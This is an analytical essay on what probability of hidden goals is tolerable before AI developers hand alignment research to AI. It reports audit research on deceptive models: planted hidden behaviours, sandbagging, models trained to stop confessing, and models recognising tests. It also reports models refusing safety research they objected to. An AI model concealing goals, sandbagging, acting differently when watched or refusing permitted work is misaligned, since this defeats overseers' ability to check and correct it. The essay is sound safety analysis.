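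Compton's own estimate can't settle the matter either, because sources report it differently. The figure mentioned earlier was three in a million, but Engels and colleagues put it at less than three in 100,000, and *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, puts it at slightly under one in three million. The highest of these figures is ninety times the lowest.

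#### From one handoff to many

A more useful part of the paper deals with repetition. Suppose developers hand control to a new generation of AI at regular intervals, any failure is permanent, and each handoff fails with probability *p*. After *n* handoffs, the chance that people are still in control is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half. If a new generation takes over every six months and each handoff has a 12.5 per cent chance of failure, the half-life is about two years and seven months. A limit of 1 per cent per handoff would raise it to about 34 years, which is still within the working life of a young researcher. To keep the total risk over ten years below 1 per cent, each handoff could have at most about a one in 2,000 chance of failure.

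The formula assumes that *p* stays the same. In alignment research, *p* might fall, since an honest AI researcher would presumably help make its successor honest. It might also rise, because each generation would be more capable than the one before. Either way, whoever sets a limit has to specify whether it applies to one handoff or to a whole series.

### What the public would accept

Another way to choose a limit is to ask the people who would bear the risk. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Noetel reports that 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the chance of death at one in 30 million per flight.

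Taken literally, this would be a very strict fixed limit, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so someone has to choose one. Noetel says that forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent or more, and calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as the public expects. That multiple depends heavily on how the two risks are compared. A 2 per cent risk spread evenly until 2100 is about one in 3,700 a year. A person who takes ten flights a year runs a yearly risk of one in three million, so AI would be about 800 times as dangerous as flying if the catastrophe killed everyone, and about 80 times if it killed one person in ten. For somebody who flies once a year, both multiples would be ten times as large. AI exceeds the limit on all of these assumptions, but the multiples range from about 80 to 8,000.

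In the same survey, half of the respondents would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 extra years of life. If everyone answered both questions, at least four in ten expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe for those benefits. They may have been thinking of the chatbot on their phone for one question and the future of civilisation for the other. It would be unwise to base a limit on either answer alone.

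Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. They were comparing two courses of action, as a developer with a comparative limit would. Their answers show that they prefer a 0.5 per cent risk to a 5 per cent risk and would wait for it, but not that they find 0.5 per cent acceptable. The question also describes a delay that works, and someone who expected other countries to continue developing AI anyway might answer differently.

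### What developers have written

Despite proposals for numerical limits, companies have moved towards comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers most often use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Many also increasingly rely on marginal risk, measured from a baseline that varies between developers. Some compare an AI with what people can do unaided.

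Whether a release meets a comparative limit can depend on the baseline. Suppose criminals have a 1 per cent chance a year of carrying out a large attack without AI, 3 per cent with the help of a rival's model, and 3.1 per cent once a developer releases its own. The new model adds 2.1 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.1 compared with the current world, where the rival's model is already available. A developer allowed to choose its baseline afterwards can make nearly any release look harmless.

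Anthropic's policy has changed from a fixed rule towards a comparative one. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company pledged to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. The pledge set no numerical limit, but it applied regardless of what competitors did. In the 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If it paused without such a lead, a less careful developer might move ahead.

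OpenAI combined fixed and comparative limits in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm, but did not say what probability would be sufficient. If a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own only if it concluded that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledged the change publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition still allows very weak safeguards if the rival has almost none.

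Developers also describe risk in words when they report on particular models. Anthropic described the sabotage risk from two of its 2025 models as very low but not negligible, which one reader could take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this ambiguity by defining "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1 per cent. On that scale, an AI alignment researcher with a 10 per cent chance of hidden goals would count as very unlikely to have them. AI developers could publish a similar scale even if they could not calculate the risk exactly, and readers would then know what they were claiming.

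### What governments have asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. The promise is worded as a fixed limit, but each company chooses its own threshold.

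Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must sort each serious risk, including loss of control, into measurable tiers, justify which tiers are acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must define the tiers by capability, but may add estimates of risk and measures of a model's propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to its goals. A developer could therefore include a limit on hidden goals in its tiers, although the code does not require this. The code also has a comparative element, which lets a developer do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Like the railway engineers' reference system, the older model must be acceptable in its own right.

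California's law on frontier AI, passed in September 2025, sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in certain ways that include escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks. They must also describe how they assess risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, which is close to the case of an AI alignment researcher that hides its goals. The law requires disclosure but does not set a maximum risk.

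| Proposal or rule | What it limits | Figure or wording | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Harm from AI, by likelihood and severity | No figure; a guide for setting capability thresholds | Fixed |
| Russell, testimony | Human extinction from AI, any cause | 1 in 100 million per year | Fixed |
| Engels and colleagues | Nothing; they estimate loss of control | No maximum | Not a limit |
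| Australian survey, safety standard | Harm from AI systems | At least as safe as aviation (1 in 30 million per flight) | Fixed |
| Australian survey, trade-off | Catastrophe from AI | Half refuse 1%, no period given | Fixed |
| Australian survey, delay | Catastrophe from AI | 80% would wait ten years for 0.5% instead of 5% | Comparative |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Models whose abilities outrun safeguards | Pause, whatever rivals do | Fixed |
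| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Catastrophe from AI | No pledge to pause without a significant lead | Mixed |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Severe harm | Sufficiently minimised; adjustable if a rival is less careful | Mixed |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks | Each company's own threshold | Fixed |
| EU code | Serious risks, including loss of control | Tiers that developers define and justify | Fixed, with comparison to reduce testing |
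| California law | Harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Disclosure only | Not a limit |

### No figure for an AI alignment researcher

None of these proposals and rules sets a maximum probability that an AI alignment researcher, or any other AI system, has hidden goals. The numerical limits all concern what an AI might do to people, and they do not specify how much of that risk may come from scheming.

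Writers on safety cases come closest to the subject, but they do not give a number. The unacceptable outcomes that Balesni and colleagues list also vary greatly in severity. They include an AI gaining the ability to run code without monitoring and an AI developing a new pathogen. A developer might tolerate a one-in-100 chance that an AI runs unmonitored code for an afternoon, but surely not the same chance that it develops a pathogen. Sabotaged alignment research is harder to rank because it is described as a "significant" delay to progress, and people would have to agree on how long a significant delay is before they could limit its probability.

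*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more recent work on controlling AI systems that may be hostile. Researchers have described how a developer could argue that such controls make a potentially misaligned AI safe enough to use, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument of this kind. The paper also points out that control techniques don't set a point at which a developer would have to conclude that the risk from automated research was too high. For example, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of sabotage attempts is better than one that catches 90 per cent, but somebody still has to decide whether 95 per cent is enough.

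A developer can derive a limit on hidden goals from a limit on catastrophe by estimating how likely hidden goals are to cause a catastrophe and how much risk comes from other sources. In the earlier example, a scheming researcher causes a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time after a handoff. If there were no other source of risk, the highest tolerable probability of hidden goals would be the limit on catastrophe divided by 0.8.

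If the danger from a handoff lasts ten years, Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year becomes one in ten million for the handoff, and the probability of hidden goals would have to be no more than about one in eight million. The survey gave no period for the 1 per cent that half of the Australians refused. If it covers the same ten years, the probability of hidden goals could be as high as 1.25 per cent, which is 100,000 times the limit derived from Russell's.

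Other dangers also count towards the limit. The example also assumed a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even if the AI researcher has no hidden goals. A developer that limits the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent could then accept a chance of up to about 6.7 per cent that the researcher has hidden goals. With a limit of 1 per cent, the developer would have to refuse the handoff even if it could prove that the researcher was honest.

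## The case for a fixed limit, and whether any test can show that it is met

A fixed limit can forbid a handoff to an AI known to be honest, so it needs a good justification. Most of the arguments for it concern the people who will apply it, who will be under pressure and risking other people's lives.

### Reasons to commit to a number

The argument for setting a fixed limit early is that people judge a tolerable risk better before they know what they would give up by keeping to it. Suppose a developer decides today that it will not hand over its alignment research to an AI if the chance that the AI has hidden goals is above 1 per cent. Two years later it has an AI that could do the work, a rival that is about to hand over its own research, and an estimate of 3 per cent. Many people in the company now have reasons to find 3 per cent acceptable. Their shares will be worth more if the handoff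 goes ahead, they have worked with the AI for months and like it, and the AI wrote some of the analysis they are using to decide. The argument is plausible, but the developer will also have learned a great deal in those two years, and a limit set today can't take that into account.

Sceptics expect the developer to abandon the limit as soon as it restricts what it can do, and they can point to Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. But people can tell when a company gives up a fixed limit, which they can't do with a general intention to weigh the risks. Anthropic had to publish a new policy, and anyone could compare it with the old one. A limit in a law, or in a contract with other developers, would last longer because the developer could not cancel it alone.

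The argument from consent would hold even if the people deciding had no weaknesses. A handoff could endanger eight billion people, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. A sincere belief that people will be better off on balance is not enough to justify imposing a serious risk on them without their agreement. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would improve the patient's chances. A fixed limit on risk gives the public some of this protection, however large the benefits look to those who want to go ahead.

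But a fixed limit ignores the danger of refusing. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent limit on catastrophe rules out the handoff even when the alternative is the race, which is 2.5 percentage points more dangerous. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that difference amounts to 200 million expected deaths, and nobody consented to the race either. A defender of the limit can reply that a developer is more responsible for dangers it creates than for dangers it fails to prevent. Many people believe something like this about killing, but it is hard to accept at this scale if the estimates are right. The better reply is that the estimates may well be wrong, since a company that wants to go ahead will tend to conclude that the alternative is worse.

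Checking a fixed limit also takes less work. To check a comparative limit, an inspector has to estimate both the risk of the handoff and what would happen without it, including what companies in other countries would do. A fixed limit requires only the first estimate. Even that is difficult, because the inspector cannot observe hidden goals and has no instrument to measure them, as police have for a driver's blood alcohol.

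*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what outside evaluators could do if they worked inside a laboratory. They could examine whether its automated tests would catch severe misalignment, and whether its alignment methods are likely to work on the models it will have in three, six and twelve months. The second task may require large experiments and the expertise of a senior alignment researcher. Such evaluators could usefully judge whether a developer had followed a sound procedure, but they could not examine the AI more deeply than the developer's own best staff can.

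Finally, a shared number could help rivals hold back. Suppose two developers each estimate the risk of their own handoff at 12.5 per cent and the risk of continuing to race at 15 per cent. Under a comparative limit, both may go ahead, and each can cite the other as the reason. If both had agreed to a ceiling of 10 per cent, neither could hand off, and each would have less to fear from waiting.

Any fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary, but this does little harm when the reasonable candidates are close together. A speed limit still makes drivers safer, because nobody gains much by arguing for 52 kilometres an hour over 50. The two limits on hidden goals derived earlier, from Russell's figure and from the Australian survey, however, differ by a factor of 100,000. Developers who had to agree on a limit would probably each prefer one that their own system could meet.

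Most of these arguments also require a way to find out whether an AI meets the limit. Rivals will not hold back for a limit that each can claim to have met, and a limit offers little protection against pressure if people can adjust the risk estimate. The argument from consent is the exception, because it supports refusing the handoff if nobody can show that an AI is safe enough.

### What a clean audit proves

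An audit here means any investigation into whether an AI has hidden goals. Suppose a developer puts the chance of hidden goals at 20 per cent before the audit, the audit catches 90 per cent of AIs that have them, and an honest AI always passes. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 200 would have hidden goals and the audit would catch 180 of them. The other 20 would pass along with the 800 honest ones, so an AI that passes has a 20 in 820 chance of hidden goals, or 2.4 per cent.

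Odds make it easier to follow what further audits do. The developer starts with odds of hidden goals of 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. An honest AI is ten times as likely to pass as a dishonest one, so each pass divides the odds by ten. After *n* passes in fully independent audits, the odds are

1/4 × (1/10)ⁿ

After two passes the probability is about 0.25 per cent, and after three it is 0.025 per cent. To get from odds of 1 to 4 down to one in a million, the developer needs evidence that favours honesty by 250,000 to 1. Five audits give only 100,000 to 1, so the developer needs six. The limit of one in eight million that follows from Russell's figure would take seven audits, and the limit of 6.7 per cent that follows from a 10 per cent ceiling on catastrophe would take one.

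The starting estimate of 20 per cent is only a judgement, and it affects the result as much as the audit does. A developer with a limit of 1 per cent fails after one audit, because the estimated risk is still 2.4 per cent. If its staff had started from 9 per cent, the same audit would have left them just under the limit, and it would be hard to prove their estimate wrong. So even when the limit is fixed, pressure on the developer can lower the starting estimate. To protect itself from its own future reasoning, a developer would have to fix both numbers in advance or let outsiders choose the starting estimate.

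### Audits that share a weakness

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an AI with hidden goals knows a trick that defeats every audit the developer can run. Of the 200 dishonest AIs, four would know the trick and would pass any number of audits. Even after endless auditing, four of the 804 remaining AIs, or about 0.5 per cent, would be dishonest. Because of this shared weakness, the probability is about 20,000 times the one in four million expected after six independent audits.

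To reach one in a million, the developer would have to be sure that the chance of such a trick was below one in 250,000. The audits cannot establish that, because an AI with the trick produces the same clean results as an honest AI. An AI with hidden goals could pass the audits simply because it is good at recognising tests, because all the audits rely on its written reasoning, or because a model with the same hidden goals runs them.

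Software engineers faced this problem when they tried to build a reliable system out of several unreliable programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three separately written programs that control a machine and vote on each action, so that the system fails only if two of them err together. The authors worked at NASA and published the paper in 1993. Suppose each program errs once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two programs err in the same run is about

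3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without that assumption, its chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100, even though each program is as reliable as before.

In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Such an experiment can reveal shared weaknesses, but Butler and Finelli point out that it cannot rule them out in very reliable programs, because joint failures would be too rare to see. In one of their examples, engineers test a system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

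There is also reason to expect joint failures even when the teams have no contact. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. AIs with hidden goals probably also differ in how well they conceal them, so one that passes the first audit is more likely to pass the second. In the extreme case, the audit catches 90 per cent of dishonest AIs because nine in ten are clumsy and the tenth could pass any audit. Further audits would then leave the probability at 2.4 per cent.

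### Three million clean trials

A developer can also give an AI a very large number of small tests. If the AI misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is one in 1,000 after 3,000 clean tests and one in a million after three million.

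For software that controls aircraft, this kind of evidence takes impossibly long to collect. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would need 114 years. They allow an exception for a system that makes only one decision a month, which could be tested on more than a million years' worth of decisions in 16 days if each test lasted a tenth of a second.

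Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how far clean results should move somebody's beliefs. For an observer with no prior opinion of a program that has run for time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Even odds of another billion hours would require a billion hours already observed without a failure. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million before starting, because the test adds little confidence.

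Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their earlier work. In 1993 they noted that aviation's version of this requirement excluded software faults. It therefore did not cover software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI.

An AI developer with thousands of copies of a model could run three million trials fairly quickly, so time is a smaller obstacle than it was for aircraft. But the rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and three million trials of one model all test the same AI, which either has hidden goals or does not. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that test results predict failures only in conditions like those of the test, and they knew of no way to carry a prediction from one environment to another. For example, an employer who counts the till on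 300 evenings and always finds it correct learns only that the cashier does not steal on evenings when the employer counts. After a handoff, people can no longer correct the AI, and a test can imitate that condition but not reproduce it.

To use clean results as evidence about hidden goals, a developer would have to count models instead of trials. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method of development by its record. If the method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

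(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next attempt still has a one-in-12 chance of failing after ten successes and no failures. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take about a million successes. The rule assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones and that somebody knows the earlier ones succeeded. Neither assumption is safe for AI models, since nobody can be certain which earlier models were honest.

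A developer would normally combine several kinds of evidence, such as a good record, long testing and a variety of audits. This helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement, because a moderately strong belief followed by a moderately informative test produces another moderately strong belief. They also doubted that mathematical proof could supply the missing confidence. A proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may not match the program in the real world, and nobody yet has such a description for hidden goals.

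### Searching for planted behaviours

The 90 per cent detection rate in the example is invented. Researchers measure real rates by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking others to find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for this purpose from an open Meta model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or inserting flaws when it writes the scoring rules for training other AIs. Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. They planted it by training the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it.

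An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then interviewed each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts. Tools that read the network's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

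The table shows what these rates would mean for the developer with a 20 per cent starting estimate, if the audits were independent and honest AIs always passed.

| Share of dishonest AIs caught | Probability of hidden goals after one pass | Independent passes needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (invented example) | 2.4% | 6 |
| 58.0% (AuditBench, best tool) | 9.5% | 15 |
| 35.5% (AuditBench, conversation only) | 13.9% | 29 |
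| 22.2% (AuditBench, hardest models) | 16.3% | 50 |

These figures are probably too favourable, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested no honest models. An agent that has to name ten suspicions will name ten for an honest model too, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an honest AI would pass. The failures were also correlated. With conversation alone, the agent found a behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one group of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Another conversation of the same kind would probably have missed that bias again, while two of the prompting tools found it in 15 of 16 attempts. A developer therefore gains more from using different audit methods than from repeating the same one, although on the hardest models the different tools were about equally unsuccessful.

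The experiment also shows a danger in repairing a model after a bad audit. Many of the models readily admitted to their behaviour at first. To make the test harder, Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to stop admitting it, and the models then confessed far less often but kept the behaviour. A developer that trained an AI until it stopped failing an audit might get the same result by accident.

People have sometimes done better than the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to conceal it. Another game, which did include honest models, went much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this game, run by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the research group FAR.AI and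 Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and gave the others odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team had 160 hours of work to decide which models were sandbagging.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and cleared only the other sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues note that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

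False alarms make both a pass and a fail less informative. If the audit in the example still catches 90 per cent of dishonest AIs but half of the honest ones fail it too, a pass leaves a 4.8 per cent chance of hidden goals, twice as high as before. A fail raises the probability only from 20 to 31 per cent. A developer eager to go ahead could reasonably call a fail inconclusive, and might repeat the audit until the AI passed.

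One encouraging result from the game was that training each of the two sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question made it perform at its full ability. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so the improvement did not show which models had been sandbagging. But if brief training would draw out an AI's best work, a developer may not need to know whether the AI was withholding it. Taylor and colleagues tried this only on questions with clear right answers, which are scarce in the conceptual part of alignment research. The training also does not address an AI that uses its full ability to pursue its own aims.

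It is unclear whether natural hidden goals would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves traces that a goal acquired gradually might not. Taylor and colleagues think that their planted behaviours may have been harder to find, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform. The models therefore did not need to plan this in writing, where an overseer might have read it. Most of the planted behaviours are also habits or biases, and an AI that plans to sabotage research has a stronger reason than a model with one of these to notice an audit and prepare for it.

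### Models that recognise tests

An audit reveals little about an AI that knows it is being audited. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

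The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of all. Even a model that scores 0.89 makes many mistakes. The benchmark also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is weak evidence of whether it considers the question unprompted during its work. The scores could also be too low, since a model that wanted to seem unaware could answer wrongly on purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested for this.

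Models sometimes mention, without prompting, that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Li and colleagues cite, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. A model can also recognise a test without writing so. When researchers reduced the internal signals associated with recognising a test in some open models, the models behaved differently in ways that matter for safety. At least some behaviour in tests therefore depends on whether the model believes it is being tested.

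#### Opportunities to sabotage safety research

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to an AI alignment researcher. The AI Security Institute put four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety work. In one kind of task, the assistant had to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, that model was the assistant itself. Another AI played the human colleagues and the computer system.

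They found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but people read a sample of these and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research, sometimes because they objected to its purpose. Refusing openly is the opposite of scheming, but each refusal meant one less chance to see what the model would do if it took the job.

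Souly and colleagues tried to make the setting realistic. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the records from real use, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time. But on the sabotage tasks, the models noticed how sensitive the work was and sometimes mentioned that it might be a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it could reason at length first. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent, or 17.1 per cent with lengthy reasoning.

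An AI's suspicion that it is being tested may be less of a problem than it looks. Souly and colleagues argue that if sensitive work always makes an AI suspect a test, it will suspect one in real sensitive work too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. The argument is good for a supervised AI, which can never be sure that nobody is watching. It is weaker after a handoff, when the AI would have plenty of evidence that people no longer check its work. Souly and colleagues also say that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is very confident of getting away with it. A handoff would give such a model its opportunity, and these are the models that a limit on hidden goals most needs to exclude.

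#### Errors in both directions

Recognising a test can also make an AI look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes between noticing that a setting is simulated and noticing that the purpose is to test alignment. A model that believes a website is fake may attack it because nobody would suffer, so the test overestimates the danger, while a model that knows its alignment is being tested may hold back, so the test underestimates it. Most of the models in the study considered, in more than half of the samples, whether the internet services they were using were simulated. They often wrote at one point that a service was real and at another that it was not. It is therefore hard to correct a result for test recognition, because the model's belief changes during the test and the correction could raise or lower the estimated danger.

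*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs showed awareness of testing so often that the results were unreliable. A regulator with a fixed limit could treat a missing assessment as a failure to meet it. Otherwise, a developer might gain from having a model that nobody can assess.

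Balesni and colleagues suggest looking inside the network for signs that an AI is trying to tell staged opportunities from real ones. An honest AI would have less reason to do this, so the attempt would be evidence of deception. The method would have to work on an AI that is good at concealment. In the auditing game, methods that read the models' internal activity flagged deception in one sandbagger, but they also wrongly flagged honest models with odd habits.

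### Limits that tests could support

Tests can help show whether a limit of a few per cent is met. With the invented audit, if the chance of a shared weakness is 2 per cent, the probability of hidden goals after two clean audits is about 0.7 per cent. That would meet the limit of 1.25 per cent derived from the Australian survey. If the chance of a shared weakness were above about 5 per cent, no number of clean audits would be enough to meet that limit. Under either assumption, audits cannot show that the limit of one in eight million is met.

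Butler and Finelli saw a similar choice between two unappealing options for software that people's lives depend on. Engineers could accept a requirement loose enough to test, or keep a strict one and give up on showing by experiment that a program met it. For an AI alignment researcher, the loose requirement would be a probability of around 1 per cent, far above what regulators accept for aircraft or reactors. The strict one would amount to a ban on handoffs until somebody invented a better kind of evidence. Someone persuaded by the argument from consent may think a ban is right. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of software, arguing that where other risks have to meet a numerical requirement, software should too, and that this should be demonstrated rigorously.

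A developer could instead fix the tests in advance and set no limit on the probability of hidden goals. It would name the audits, the people who run them and the results that count as failure, much as aviation regulators accept a disciplined development process for software they cannot test exhaustively. Outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to the list, and rivals could adopt the same one. The developer would also find it embarrassing to drop an audit shortly before the handoff. But an AI could pass every audit and still have a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of hidden goals, and the developer could not tell from the list whether to accept that risk.

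## Setting the limit by comparison with the alternative

A developer can decide whether the remaining chance of hidden goals is acceptable by asking what would happen if it refused the handoff.

This approach comes from decision theory. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) was a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that became the book *Acceptable Risk* a year later. It argued that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than between risks alone. Someone who stands on a chair to change a light bulb accepts a small chance of a broken wrist because the alternative is sitting in the dark. If a neighbour brings a stepladder, the chair becomes a bad choice, although it is no more dangerous than before. So no single level of risk is acceptable in every decision.

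The answer also depends on which options people consider. A National Academies report mentions a 1970s comparison of coal and nuclear power that left out the option of slower growth in energy demand, which would have required fewer power stations of either kind. A developer that compares a handoff only with a race could make the same mistake by overlooking a joint pause, although people disagree about which alternatives are realistic.

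### Safer than human oversight

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to handoffs in 2025. He asked only whether passing the work to AI is safer than continuing with human oversight. He set aside whether a handoff is safe in an absolute sense, partly because the AIs might run into safety problems they had no time to solve, and nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

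Clymer argues that an AI need not be perfectly aligned to be safer than human overseers. Humans can leak secrets, tamper with training data, side with a hostile AI, or stop paying attention after too many false alarms. They also care about their own careers and their colleagues' approval.

To simplify the comparison, he imagines a company that stays the same except that an AI replaces each human overseer. The handoff is then safer if two conditions hold. The capability condition is that the AIs are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task. The trust condition is that they are about as safe as they appear, so that they remain safer than human researchers until the task is finished.

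Neither condition includes a probability. If every replacement is better than the person it replaces in every relevant respect, the company as a whole should be safer, whatever its absolute risk. This requirement is stricter than the French railway principle, which compares only total danger.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be easier to check, because ability shows in behaviour. A company could interview the AIs, watch them at work, and test them on old research. For example, it could remove a year of safety research from an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers the results. The trust condition is harder to check because an AI that hides its goals also behaves well. His suggestions for supporting it include evidence that the AIs are not faking their good behaviour, automated checks designed so that harm would require several AIs to misbehave at once, and paying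 AIs to report each other.

Replacing people one for one with AIs works less well if the AIs are all copies of one model. Clymer gives the example of an idea, perhaps a piece of philosophy, that changes the values of every copy that reads it. A human overseer might have noticed and stopped this. He therefore requires that the AIs be no more likely to go wrong together than an AI and a human would be, which few developers could show for such copies.

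His comparison deliberately covers only the danger from the developer's own AI systems. It leaves out the benefits of faster progress and the danger from everyone else's systems.

### The indifference point

Ryan Greenblatt includes those other dangers in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling potentially hostile AI systems. Greenblatt uses "defer" to mean letting AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with threats from outside the company.

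Greenblatt thinks that whether to defer to AIs depends on the alternatives as well as on how likely the handoff is to go well. A developer reaches the "indifference point" when its best guess is that deferring is exactly as good as the alternatives. It should not hand off before then, and it may still be taking an enormous risk if it hands off afterward. Greenblatt warns that handing off at the indifference point might eventually be extremely risky as time runs out. If there is little enough time, he thinks it could make sense to defer as a last resort even to AIs that are probably scheming.

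He does not recommend getting into that position, saying that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. He also notes a circularity in the idea, because the indifference point depends on whether the developer can persuade others to act differently, and a good case that the handoff is dangerous might persuade them.

### Working out the break-even probability

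Greenblatt describes the indifference point in words, but four numbers are enough to calculate it:

- *p* is the probability that the AI has hidden goals.
- *h* is the risk of catastrophe after a handoff if it has them.
- *r* is the risk of catastrophe after a handoff if it does not.
- *q* is the risk of catastrophe under the alternative.

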